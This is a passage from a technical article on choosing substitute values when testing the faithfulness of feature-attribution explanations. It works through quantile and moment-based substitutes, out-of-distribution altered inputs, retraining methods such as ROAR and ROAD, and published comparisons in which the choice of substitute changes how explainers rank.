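| Mean, ± 1 and ± 2, weighted 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 | 3.00 | 0.83 |
| Quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 3.23 | 0 |
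| Ten quantiles at 5%, 15%, …, 95% | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The pair gives the exact drop for the smooth curve, while the mean overstates it by a third. Neither shows any effect for the jump, because none of their values is above 1.5. Substituting +2 raises the output by the full 10, but a tester who looked only at that value would greatly overestimate the feature's influence for most applicants.

Using more Gauss–Hermite points reduces the error from jumps only slowly. *New Point Estimates for Probability Moments* (Zhao and Ono, 2000) lists the values and weights for five and seven points. The five-point rule gives an average rise of 0.11, and the seven-point rule gives 0.31. Their outermost points are also 2.86 and 3.75 standard deviations from the mean, where a lender may have no records.

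Quantiles handle thresholds better. The tester sorts the records by value, divides them into K groups of equal size, and uses the middle value of each group with a weight of 1/K. A single jump then causes an error of at most 1/(2K) of its height, whatever the shape of the distribution, because a threshold can split only one group and the tester miscounts at most half of that group. With five quantiles, a jump of 10 causes an error of at most 1, whereas with the mean ± 1 pair the error can reach 3.4, when the threshold lies just inside one of the two points.

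The bound also covers a response with many steps, such as a tree ensemble's, if the tester adds up the heights of all the rises and falls. Quantiles are therefore safer for tree models and for models whose response is unknown. They do introduce a small error on smooth curves, because the middle values understate how far the most extreme groups extend.

### Mean and random replacement on beer reviews

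*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) compared mean and random replacement on a neural network that predicted aroma ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from beer reviews. The network's input for each word was an embedding, a list of 100 numbers.

They picked a random word from a random review 10,000 times and replaced it with either the average embedding of the vocabulary or a random word, drawn according to how often words appeared in the training reviews. The mean change in the prediction was −0.00070 (standard deviation 0.013) with the average embedding and −0.00074 (standard deviation 0.018) with random words.

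Carter and colleagues expected the two strategies to agree on a linear model and concluded that the strategies were roughly equivalent on this network as well. They chose the mean for their own explanation method because random replacement takes more computation and gives different explanations on different runs. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros, replacing it with the network's padding embedding, and deleting the word each changed the predictions more, which they took as a sign that these options were not neutral.

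The experiment gives only limited support for using the mean in a faithfulness test. It compares the overall distributions of changes rather than the changes for each word, so large disagreements about individual words could cancel in the averages. Most of the words also hardly mattered. In reviews with strong predictions, the paper's method needed a median of only 3.9% of the text to preserve the prediction. Masking one of those words typically lowered the prediction by 0.011, compared with about 0.000015 for the other words. Any two substitutes would look similar on a sample made up mostly of words that barely affect the prediction. A stronger comparison would use only the words that matter and correlate the drops from the two substitutes word by word.

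### Combining the results from several values

With more than one substitute per feature, the tester has to reduce several drops to one number before comparing them with the attributions.

The signed mean keeps the direction of each change and averages them with the weights. It estimates the average over random draws. On a linear model, however, symmetric offsets from the mean add nothing. For a feature with weight w, mean m and standard deviation s, the signed mean is

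½ [ w(x − m − s) + w(x − m + s) ] = w(x − m)

which is the drop from replacing the feature with its mean. A tester who knows that the model is linear can save the extra queries, since the offsets do not even remove the mean's blind spot.

The absolute mean removes the signs before averaging. On a linear model with the same pair of offsets, it equals

|w| × (|x − m| or s, whichever is larger)

A feature within one standard deviation of its mean therefore scores |w|s, which measures sensitivity, while a feature further away scores |w| times its distance from the mean, which measures contribution. The absolute mean thus measures sensitivity for some features and contribution for others.

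The maximum is the largest absolute drop. It is the easiest to misread because it depends on the most extreme substitute and tends to grow with the number of values tried.

The three choices give different results on the linear model from the earlier section, f = 4a + b + 2c with the input a = 1, b = 5 and c = 1. We assume each feature has a standard deviation of 1.

| Feature | Drop at mean − 1 | Drop at mean + 1 | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Maximum |
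|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The SHAP attributions of 0, 3 and 2 correlate perfectly with the signed mean but at −0.65 with the absolute mean. The gradient's correlations are −1.00 and +0.65. The features tie on the maximum, so the correlation is undefined. Changing only the last line of the tester's code can therefore reverse the verdict, as changing the substitute can.

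The signed mean suits explainers meant to measure a contribution relative to an average, such as SHAP. The absolute mean suits a developer who wants to know whether the model relies on a feature at all, provided the tester also takes absolute values of the attributions. The maximum is best used for screening. In the jump example, the signed mean of the five weighted values is a rise of only 0.83, but the maximum of 10 reveals a threshold that the tester should examine. The tester should try the same number of values for every feature, since a feature with twenty substitutes has more chances to produce a large maximum than one with five.

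### Features that do not fit the bell curve

Standard-deviation offsets from the mean assume a continuous, roughly symmetric feature. Many columns in a table are nothing like that.

#### Skewed features

Incomes usually have a long upper tail, so equal steps up and down from the mean do not represent them well. The tester can keep two values but move and reweight them according to the skewness, ν, which is the average of z³. Rosenblueth's method allows for this. With r = √(1 + ν²/4), the values and weights are

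- upper value: mean + (r + ν/2) standard deviations, with weight ½ (1 − ν/2r)
- lower value: mean − (r − ν/2) standard deviations, with weight ½ (1 + ν/2r)

If the lender's incomes have a skewness of 1.5, r is 1.25. The upper value is 100, two standard deviations above the mean, with a weight of 0.2. The lower value is 50, half a standard deviation below the mean, with a weight of 0.8. The pair matches the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the incomes, so it is again exact up to degree three. When the skewness is zero, the formula reduces to equally weighted values one standard deviation above and below the mean.

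Engineers have used different versions of this idea. *Probabilistic operational management of a renewable-based microgrid considering uncertainties*, a study of a small power grid, explains that Harr's version needs less computation but works only for symmetric variables. The study uses Hong's version, which also handles asymmetric ones.

#### Bounded features

The usual offsets can fall outside the possible range. Missed payments have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the lower offset is −0.5 missed payments. Raising it to zero makes the substitute possible, but the two values are then 0 and 1.5, and their average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The refused applicant's drop on the linear loan model is then 12.5 instead of 15.

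Even a correction for skewness may not keep every substitute value within the variable's range. Zhao and Ono test a variable with an exponential distribution, which is never negative and has a mean and standard deviation of 1. An older three-point formula that adjusts for skewness and for the weight of the tails puts its lowest point at −0.45. They instead choose the points on a normal scale and convert each to the value at the same percentile of the actual distribution. For the three-value rule, the substitutes become approximately the 4th percentile, the median and the 96th percentile of the records, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and none can fall outside the records' range.

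The conversion also works for curves that are steep near the boundary. Zhao and Ono estimate the average of −ln(x) for the exponential variable, which is 0.5772. Three converted points give 0.578, and seven match the exact average to five decimal places. The skewness-adjusted pair, 0.59 and 3.41, stays within the variable's range but gives only 0.28, because neither value is close enough to zero to fall on the steep part of the curve.

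#### Features with two peaks

Suppose half the applicants work about 20 hours a week and the other half about 40. The mean is 30 hours, which hardly anyone works, and the three-value rule adds 13 and 47. The standard deviation is about 10, so the mean ± 1 standard deviation gives about 20 and 40, which are good choices because they match the hours the two groups work.

The mean plus and minus one standard deviation misses the peaks when they differ in size. If 80% of applicants work 40 hours and 20% work 20, the mean is 36 and the standard deviation is 8, so the offsets are 28 and 44. The tester should instead use the peaks, 20 and 40, weighted by their shares, 0.2 and 0.8.

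When the peaks are less obvious, a clustering procedure can find them. *The Representative Points of Generalized Alpha Skew-t Distribution and Applications* describes one that chooses a few points to represent a skewed distribution. It starts from a set of quantiles, assigns every value to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the points stop moving. Each point's weight is the share of values in its group. The weighted points have the correct mean, so they are exact on a linear model, but they understate the spread because they omit the variation within each group.

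#### Yes–no features and counts

If 10% of applicants are on a blocklist, coded as 1, the feature has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The values one standard deviation below and above the mean are −0.2 and 0.4, neither of which appears in the training data. Switching the feature to its other value avoids this problem and takes one query.

The tester then has to decide whether to weight the drop from switching the feature by the probability that a random draw would change it. A random draw leaves the feature unchanged when it picks the same value. The average drop over random draws is therefore 0.9 times the drop from switching for an applicant on the blocklist, and 0.1 times that drop for an applicant who is not on it. The weighted drop is the right one to compare with SHAP, while the unweighted drop measures the effect of changing the entry.

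The same approach works for counts with few possible values. The tester tries each value once and weights it by its share of the records. On the lender's decision tree, this gives the exact average drop, while substituting the mean does not.

#### Categories

Programs often store categories as numbers, such as 1 for renting, 2 for a mortgage and 3 for owning a home outright. An average of 1.8 is then meaningless, as is a standard deviation. Other programs use a separate yes–no column for each category. Replacing these columns one at a time can produce an applicant who both rents and owns the same home, or who does neither.

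The tester should treat the columns as one feature by adding their attributions together, switching the whole group to each alternative category, and weighting the results by how common the categories are. With hundreds of categories, such as postcodes, the tester can query the most common ones and a random sample of the rest. Words in a text are also categories, and the average embedding in the beer-review experiment did not belong to any word.

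### Values for one feature do not cover combinations

Every rule so far replaces one feature at a time and leaves the others at the input's own values. That is enough to compute a single-feature correlation, which takes about 600 queries per prediction for 300 features with two substitute values each.

Scores such as deletion curves and faithfulness correlation replace several features together, so choosing values for each feature separately is not enough. Suppose the output is a × b, where a and b are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both equal 1 in the input. The original output is 1. Replacing both features at random gives an average output of 0, so the average drop is 1. If the tester instead sets both features to +1 and then both to −1, the output is 1 each time, so the average drop is 0 and the test misses the interaction.

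Using every combination of plus and minus corrects this, because the four outputs are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0. *Rosenbleuth's Point Estimate Method*, an engineering appendix, lists the same four combinations for two variables. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features need more than a million queries.

Engineers often avoid this computation by varying one quantity at a time and adding up the effects. Zhao and Ono tested this shortcut on a formula with three skewed variables, two of which interact. In their most variable case, seven points per variable gave an average of 6.19 instead of the exact 6.22, almost entirely because the shortcut ignores the interaction. A measure of tail heaviness came out at 561 instead of 15,610. A few values per feature can thus give a good estimate of the average but almost no reliable information about the extremes.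 The average was close because the interaction in this formula was weak, whereas in a × b the interaction is the whole effect.

A practical compromise is to choose plus or minus at random for each feature in the set and average the results over several such patterns. This brings back some sampling error, but every substitute value still comes from the chosen offsets. The tester can also take the signs from a balanced table, in which every pair of features receives all four sign combinations equally often. For 300 features, the table needs only 304 rows, and it averages products of two features exactly.

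Neither method accounts for correlations between features. Copying values together from a few real records, like the ten reference patients used by Umbrico and colleagues, preserves how the replaced features combine with each other, but not how they combine with the features left unchanged.

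## Checking whether the altered inputs are realistic

Replacing a feature leaves related features unchanged, so even a substitute value that is ordinary on its own can create an out-of-distribution input.

### Changing height but not weight

Suppose a clinic's patients have a mean height of 170 cm and a mean weight of 70 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 10 kg and a correlation of 0.8. One patient is 190 cm tall and weighs 90 kg. If a tester changes only the height, to 150 cm, the altered input pairs that height with a weight of 90 kg. The clinic's records contain patients of that height and patients of that weight, but hardly ever a patient with both.

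The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. It counts standard deviations from the centre of the data, with an adjustment for correlation. For two features,

distance² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two values in standard deviations from their means and ρ is the correlation. The last column below assumes normal distributions.

| Height | Weight | Distance | Patients at least this unusual |
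|---|---|---|---|
| 190 cm (own value) | 90 kg | 2.1 | 11% |
| 170 cm (mean) | 90 kg | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| 150 cm | 90 kg | 6.3 | 2 in a billion |

The mean is a milder choice than 150 cm, but it still turns a fairly ordinary patient into a very unusual one.

### Why the drop becomes ambiguous

Suppose every patient's weight in kilograms is their height in centimetres minus 100. Three models calculate a drug dose from height and weight, and agree on every patient in the records. The tester replaces the tall patient's height with the mean of 170 and leaves the weight at 90.

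| Model | Original dose | Dose with height replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Height − 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 2 × weight − (height − 100) | 90 | 110 | −20 |

All three formulas fit the training data equally well, so the data can't determine which one a training run finds. That depends on the type of model, its settings and the random numbers that start the process.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example in which a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester replaces the word with a special marker for missing text. The marker never appeared in training. Every measured drop in the network's output therefore depends on its output for the marker, which comes largely from the network's starting values and settings rather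 than from anything it learned.

Hase and colleagues also identify a weakness in the usual complaint about strange inputs, which is that for one trained model, the replacement certainly caused the drop. If the clinic uses the second model, a wrong height will change the dose. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while a drop on an unfamiliar input may reflect an accident of training.

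### Shifting several related features

Adding the same offset to several related features can produce a less realistic input than shifting only one. Suppose an applicant has worked for 20 years and has 25 years left until retirement, which makes a working life of 45 years. Adding ten years to the first feature makes the working life 55 years, and adding ten to both makes it 65. In real records, the years left until retirement fall as the years worked rise, but the offset raises both.

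When features rise and fall together, the result of the check depends on how many of them the tester shifts. In one example, every pair of ten features has a correlation of 0.9, and the tester starts with each feature at its mean and adds two standard deviations to some of them.

| Features shifted | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 10.1 |
| All 10 | 2.1 |

A typical real record is about 3.2 from the centre. Shifting all ten features produces a realistic input because they normally move together, but shifting five produces a less realistic input than shifting one. A deletion curve includes such partly shifted inputs before the whole group is replaced. The random sets of features used in the faithfulness correlation also tend to split groups.

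### Drawing substitutes from similar records

Conditional draws avoid strange combinations of values, but records that exactly match the input on the unchanged features are often scarce. The tester can instead draw from the input's nearest neighbours, the records most similar to it on those features.

In the clinic's original records, patients who weigh 90 kg have an average height of 186 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. Conditional draws therefore move the tall patient's height by 4 cm on average, while marginal draws move it by 20 cm. For a linear model, the average drop is one fifth as large with conditional draws as with marginal draws. If weight determines height exactly, the only possible conditional draw is the patient's own height, and the drop is zero for all three dose models. The altered inputs are then perfectly realistic, but the test can't detect that two of the models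 use height.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compared the two kinds of draw on six datasets, using random forests, which average many decision trees. For 20 predictions per dataset, it ranked the features with marginal draws and then with draws from the 20, 50 or 200 nearest training records. It measured nearness using only the two features most correlated with the one being replaced.

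Kendall's rank correlation between the marginal and nearest-neighbour rankings was 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices and 0.80 to 0.82 on medical insurance charges. If there were no ties, 21% to 27% of feature pairs changed order on the house data and about 10% on the insurance data. The largest changes involved strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude. On the house data, agreement was highest with 200 neighbours, as expected, because sampling from a larger pool is closer to a marginal draw.

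Oh varied the explainer's sampling, not the substitutes in a replacement test. But the explainer scores each feature by the average drop from replacing only that feature, which is also what a single-feature test measures. The study therefore suggests that the drops in such a test could change order by a similar amount. It did not score SHAP or LIME against the two sets of drops, so it doesn't show whether either would pass with one kind of draw and fail with the other.

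The search for neighbours adds little computing time. With random forests, a full analysis of feature pairs took 2.24 seconds per prediction with nearest neighbours and 2.08 with marginal draws. The larger difficulty is having enough data to find close matches. If the tester matches on hundreds of features, even the nearest record may be far away, but matching on only two can still produce replacements that break links with the other features.

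### Replacing related features together

The tester can also replace correlated features together. In the dose example, the tester copies both height and weight from a patient who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. All three models then return a dose of 70, a drop of 20. The altered input is realistic, and unlike with a conditional draw, the drop is not zero. The tester compares this drop with the sum of the two features' attributions.

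This takes fewer queries than replacing the features separately, but it doesn't test how the explainer divided the credit within the group. Attributions of 20 and 0, 0 and 20, or 10 and 10 would all pass. The groups depend on how strong a correlation the tester requires. If the threshold is low and the table has hundreds of columns, chains of correlated features may join most of them into one group. Raising the threshold leaves weaker correlations between groups, which the replacement still breaks.

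When the tester offsets a feature, they can also shift related features by the amounts estimated from the data. For example, a tester who raises height by one standard deviation (10 cm) would also raise weight by 8 kg.

### Rules that every record must follow

Some links between features are exact rules. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies models that classify network traffic as normal or an attack, and lists four types of rule. The right-hand column gives a mean replacement that would break each one.

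| Type | Rule | A replacement that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The protocol columns mark exactly one protocol | Setting them to their averages, such as 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Order | Maximum packet length ≥ mean ≥ minimum | Giving a connection with only short packets the dataset's average for mean length |
| Gate | Flags that belong to the TCP protocol are zero for other traffic | Giving a non-TCP connection the average flag value |
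| Derived | Length range = maximum − minimum | Replacing the maximum but not the range |

Replacing every feature with its mean would satisfy the order and derived rules, because averages preserve them. But a faithfulness test replaces only some features, which can break these rules.

The study computed its own faithfulness score by replacing top-ranked features with their means and correlating the resulting changes in output with the attributions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this replacement can break the rules, but they did not track which altered records broke them. It is therefore unknown how much of each score came from impossible traffic.

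They also built a version of LIME that samples within protocols and repairs each altered record before querying the model. Its faithfulness score had the opposite sign from ordinary LIME's in 5 of 12 comparisons. On the neural network, its average score over four datasets was −0.07, compared with 0.28 for ordinary LIME. The test used mean replacement both times and only LIME's sampling and repair changed, so these results are not evidence that a different substitute changes the verdict. The lower score also doesn't show that the repaired explanations are worse, because they describe the model's behaviour on repaired records, while the test may have used records that break the rules.

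The paper proves that any explainer or test that queries only inputs that follow the rules must give the same result for two models that respond identically to those inputs. If a query breaks a rule, the results can differ, as they do for the three dose models.

Another remedy would be to repair the altered records during the test. The tester would restore the order of minimum, mean and maximum, set inactive flags to zero, and recalculate fields such as the range. This takes little computation, but someone has to write the rules for each dataset. A repair may also change several features after the tester has replaced one, so the drop can no longer be attributed to that feature alone.

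### Retraining on altered data

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) for images in 2019. It trains a new model on the altered inputs so that they resemble the data the model has been trained on.

1. Use an explainer to rank the pixels of every image.
2. Replace a set share of the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images, then repeat with larger shares.

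A rapid fall in accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. Testing ten explainers at five removal levels requires training 50 new models. The test judges each explainer across a whole dataset, so it can't settle a dispute about a single decision, such as a refused loan.

The new models may use different features from the original model. Suppose an explainer correctly reports that the second dose model uses only height. After the tester removes height, a new model can learn to predict the dose from weight just as accurately, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score.

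#### The pattern of replaced pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good explainer marks the object. After the tester blanks out the marked pixels, the blank patch still shows which side the object was on. A retrained model can learn to use the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives the good explainer a poor score.

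They describe this leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the correct class, M the pattern of replaced pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the accuracy a retrained model can reach. On the right, the first term is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the pattern is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the pattern. The third is the information about the class that the pattern would add beyond what the altered image already provides.

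In the left–right example, with an empty background and both sides equally likely, the terms add up to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so the model can reach 100% accuracy without seeing the object. If the substitute blended perfectly into the background, the pattern would no longer be visible and the terms would add up to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, as it should.

Replaced values in a table can leak the label in the same way. The number of missed payments is always a whole number, so substituting the average of 0.5 shows which cells were replaced. If an explainer ranks missed payments first mainly for refused applicants, a retrained model could predict refusals from the presence of that 0.5.

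#### Hiding the pattern

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD (Remove and Debias), which makes the replaced pixels hard to find. Its noisy linear imputation fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise. They report that retraining the model then makes no significant difference to the results, so the tester can skip it and save up to 99% of the computation.

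ROAD reduces the leak but can't always remove it. According to the paper, if both the pattern and the altered image depend on the class, they must share some information. Filling a gap from its surroundings can also restore what the tester meant to remove, as in Picard and colleagues' example of the husky and the snow. The main evidence for ROAD is that it ranks explainers more consistently, whether the tester removes the most or the least important pixels first. This consistency is desirable, but both removal orders can produce the same wrong ranking.

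The method also depends on pixels having neighbours. The closest equivalent for tabular data is to predict the missing value from the other columns and add noise, but this is a form of conditional draw and has the same drawback.

### Preparing a model for missing features

A tester can also train a model to handle gaps in general, without using an explainer to choose them. In *F-Fidelity* (2025), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues do this with a copy of the original model.

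They fine-tune the copy, which means training it a little further, on inputs with randomly chosen features removed. The random choice prevents an explainer's pattern from leaking the class. During the test, they remove a random part of the top-ranked features and limit the total to the share that the copy saw in training:

share of the top features removed = min(α, β × number of features / number of top features)

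Here α is the share of the explainer's list that the tester would like to remove, and β is the largest share of the whole input removed in training. If the input has 300 features and the explainer lists 100 of them, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the tester would like to remove 50 features but stops at 30, which is 10% of the input.

One fine-tuned copy serves every explainer, so the method needs much less training than ROAR. To test it, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from one explainer and added increasing amounts of random noise. Explanations with less noise should rank higher, so the test has a known order to recover. The table shows rank correlations with that order when the test removes important features, with signs flipped so that 1 means perfect agreement. "Partial removal" removes a random part of the top features without fine-tuning. SmoothGrad Squared and GradCAM are explainers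 for image networks.

| Data and explainer | Ordinary test | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet images, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film-review sentences, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, the ordinary test and ROAR mostly ranked the noisier explanations higher. F-Fidelity did best, although it did not recover the full order. On three of the four rows, partial removal did just as well without fine-tuning. On text, the ordinary test already ranked the explanations perfectly, and the paper recommends simpler metrics when a model is robust to missing features.

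This experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect random noise in an explanation. Deciding between SHAP and integrated gradients is harder, because they may differ systematically and no one knows which should rank higher. The study covered images, time series and text, but not tabular data. The test also uses a fine-tuned copy of the model in use. If fine-tuning changed which features the copy relies on, a faithful explanation of the original could fail the test.

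Hase and colleagues train the original model to expect missing inputs, so they don't need a separate copy. For every text in a training batch, they add a second version that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. Accuracy on six text datasets fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. They can then test the model that people will use, with altered inputs that resemble ones from its training.

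The developer has to train the model on inputs with random gaps before deployment, so this method doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model. Hase and colleagues also don't claim that it removes all influence of random starting values. It prepares a model for missing words, but not for an impossible combination of height and weight.

### Describing the model or the data

Even if conditional draws were perfect, testers would still disagree about whether to use them or marginal draws. According to Oh, marginal draws show how the model responds when a feature changes, while conditional draws show effects within the data.

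The first dose model uses only weight. Suppose a tester keeps the tall patient's height and replaces weight. With conditional draws, the new weight is always 90 because the height is 190, so the dose stays at 90 and height appears sufficient for the prediction. With marginal draws, the average dose falls to 70. The conditional result is true of the patients, since their height does reveal the dose, but the formula itself ignores height, and the marginal result reflects that.

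The same difference can arise when a lender's model ignores a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, that correlates with postcode. An auditor needs marginal draws to check whether the model uses the attribute, and conditional draws to check whether the attribute helps predict who gets refused. Oh keeps marginal draws as the default because the aim is to describe the model, but recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

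#### The suppressor objection

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that describing the model is not enough. They base this objection on suppressor variables, which are features that improve a prediction without being related to the outcome themselves.

One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict better by subtracting the part due to age. Suppose it calculates

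risk = blood pressure − (100 + 0.5 × age)

A 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 has a risk score of 20. If the tester replaces the age with 40 and keeps the blood pressure, the score rises to 30. An explainer that attributes a large effect to age therefore passes the test, although age is unrelated to the disease. If the patient really were 40 and otherwise the same, the blood pressure would be 140 and the score would still be 20, so the score rises only because the tester changed the age without adjusting the blood pressure to match.

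Haufe and colleagues conclude that replacement tests make such attributions look faithful, and they criticize ROAR and ROAD for the same reason. Conditional draws don't necessarily solve the problem, since the paper lists SHAP with conditional draws among the methods that give credit to suppressors. A doctor who reads the explanation may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor.

The reply is that faithfulness concerns the model and not the world. This model uses age, so an explanation that attributed nothing to age would hide that a wrong date of birth changes the score. Oh makes the same distinction in writing that a different method "describes the model, not the world".

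This reply defends the test but doesn't justify every use of its result. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses in order to remove the others. They object to using the same scores to find causes of disease or to judge whether a model treats a protected attribute unfairly. A large drop could mean that the model uses the attribute as evidence, or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from other features. To tell which, an auditor needs to know how the features and the outcome are related in the data.

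### Practical checks

The tester can standardize the features and measure the distance from each altered input to its nearest training record, then do the same for real records held back from training. If the distances are much larger for the altered inputs, those inputs are probably out of distribution.

With many features, a replacement can break the relationship between two of them while barely changing the overall distance. Two unrelated records with 300 independent standardized features are typically about 24.5 apart, and moving one value by three standard deviations raises this to only about 24.7. The tester should therefore also measure distance using just the replaced feature and the few features most correlated with it. For the clinic's patient, this would reveal the mismatch between height and weight.

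**Range and rule violations.** The tester checks every altered input against the observed range of each feature and any known rules, then calculates

violation rate = altered inputs that break at least one rule / all altered inputs

El-Mahmoud and colleagues define a similar rate, as well as the probability that a run contains any violation. The rate is more useful for a long test. If each input independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, a run of 100 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation, even though 99% of its inputs are expected to be valid. A low rate doesn't prove that the inputs are realistic, because a height of 150 cm and a weight of 90 kg can be unrealistic together even though each is within range and they break no rule.

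One check is to look at the model's output when every feature is replaced. An input made entirely of substitute values should give the model no particular reason to predict one outcome. On the loan model, replacing every feature with its average gives a risk score of 45, the same as the average score. If a fraud model returned a probability of 0.95 for its fully replaced input when the average was 0.02, the substitutes themselves would be raising the fraud probability. Picard and colleagues found this problem with ResNet50, which confidently classified plain images.

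A reasonable output here doesn't clear the partly replaced inputs. The all-average network record satisfies the order rules that a half-replaced record can break.

**Agreement between training runs.** A developer can train the same type of model several times with different random starting values. If the models agree on real records but disagree on the altered ones, the drops depend on chance differences between training runs, as they did in the dose example.

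When these checks flag some inputs, the tester can recompute the verdict without them. If the ranking of explainers changes, the original verdict depended on unrealistic inputs. If the ranking stays the same, the tester still needs to check which features the remaining inputs test, because the excluded inputs are often the ones used to test the most strongly correlated features.

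## How far verdicts have moved in published comparisons

In published comparisons, changing the substitute values sometimes reverses the order of the explainers and sometimes changes only their scores. Only a change in order would lead a tester to choose a different explainer. The most useful comparisons keep the model and the explanations fixed and change only the substitute values.

### Zero and the training average on tables

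Bhatt and colleagues computed their faithfulness correlation for six explainers with two substitutes, zero and the training average. The models were small neural networks trained on census records (Adult), iris flower measurements, and intensive-care records from the MIMIC database, the last to predict sepsis. The six explainers included Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input.

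The table gives the scores for Adult with two features replaced at a time, and for MIMIC with 10 and then 20. Higher scores are better.

| Explainer | Adult, zero | Adult, average | MIMIC (10), zero | MIMIC (10), average | MIMIC (20), zero | MIMIC (20), average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
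| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

On the iris data, the six explainers ranked in the same order with both substitutes. On Adult, SHAP stayed first but the gradient explainer rose from last to second, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.26. On MIMIC, the correlation was 0.83 with sets of 10 features and −0.41 with sets of 20, where the gradient explainer rose from last to first.

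Some of these explainers also need a reference, and it is unclear from the paper whether that reference changed with the substitute. The gradient and gradient times input have no such setting, so they provide the cleanest comparison. With zero as the substitute, gradient times input scored better than the gradient on all the datasets, as expected given its built-in reference of zero. With the average as the substitute, the gradient scored better on Adult and on MIMIC with sets of 20, and worse in the other two cases.

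The MIMIC column has the most striking results but is also the least reliable. Bhatt and colleagues describe the data as having 17 features, yet the test uses sets of 20, so either the data preparation split some features into several columns or one of the numbers is wrong. If the model had only slightly more than 20 inputs, the test replaced nearly all of them each time. The scores are averages over several runs of at least 50 records each, reported without error ranges, so small gaps between explainers mean little.

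### Noise and marginal draws on tables

The US bank Capital One has published a procedure for testing explanations of tabular models. It uses a version of the deletion curve that tracks the model's accuracy instead of its output. The worked example replaces each removed feature with its average in the training data. The procedure adds two comparison lines, one for a random ranking of the features and one for a model trained on shuffled labels. A curve that falls below the shuffled-label line suggests that the altered inputs are out of distribution, because removing information should not make a model less accurate than one that never had any.

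The example uses one substitute throughout. A later paper from the bank compares two. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, trained a neural network on Spambase, a public table for detecting junk email, and explained it using integrated gradients with four references:

- the median of each feature;
- a sample of the training data;
- five records from the opposite class;
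- the five most similar records.

They added a set of random attributions as a control and scored all five sets of explanations by the prediction gap on important features, once with small Gaussian noise and once with marginal draws.

The two tests ranked the explanations differently. With Gaussian noise, random attributions did better than integrated gradients measured from the median, which Barr and colleagues took as a sign that the noise test was the worse of the two. The result also depended on how many features were replaced. In the noise test, the opposite-class reference was best for up to 11 features, the training sample for 12 to 41, and the median after that.

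The random attributions may have scored better because the test measures sensitivity, and integrated gradients can do badly on it even when it describes each feature's contribution correctly. Most Spambase features count how often a particular word appears, and many have a median of zero. For those features, integrated gradients measured from the median gives no attribution to a word that the email doesn't contain, but adding noise to that word's count can still change the output.

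The same mismatch could affect another experiment by Barr and colleagues. They took correct explanations of a logistic regression model, computed as each feature's weight times its value, and shuffled a growing share of them between records. A good test should give lower scores as more explanations are matched to the wrong record. The area under the bank's deletion-type curve reflected each increase in shuffling, but the prediction gap did not. In a logistic model, small noise mainly tests the weights, which are the same for every record, so an explanation from another record may score just as well.

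The Spambase comparison covers one network and one explainer, and Barr and colleagues present the change in order as a chart without a rank correlation. The comparison shows that the problem occurs with tabular data, but not how common it is. More recently, Oh (2026) compared marginal and nearest-neighbour draws but did not score competing explainers.

### Six substitutes for time series

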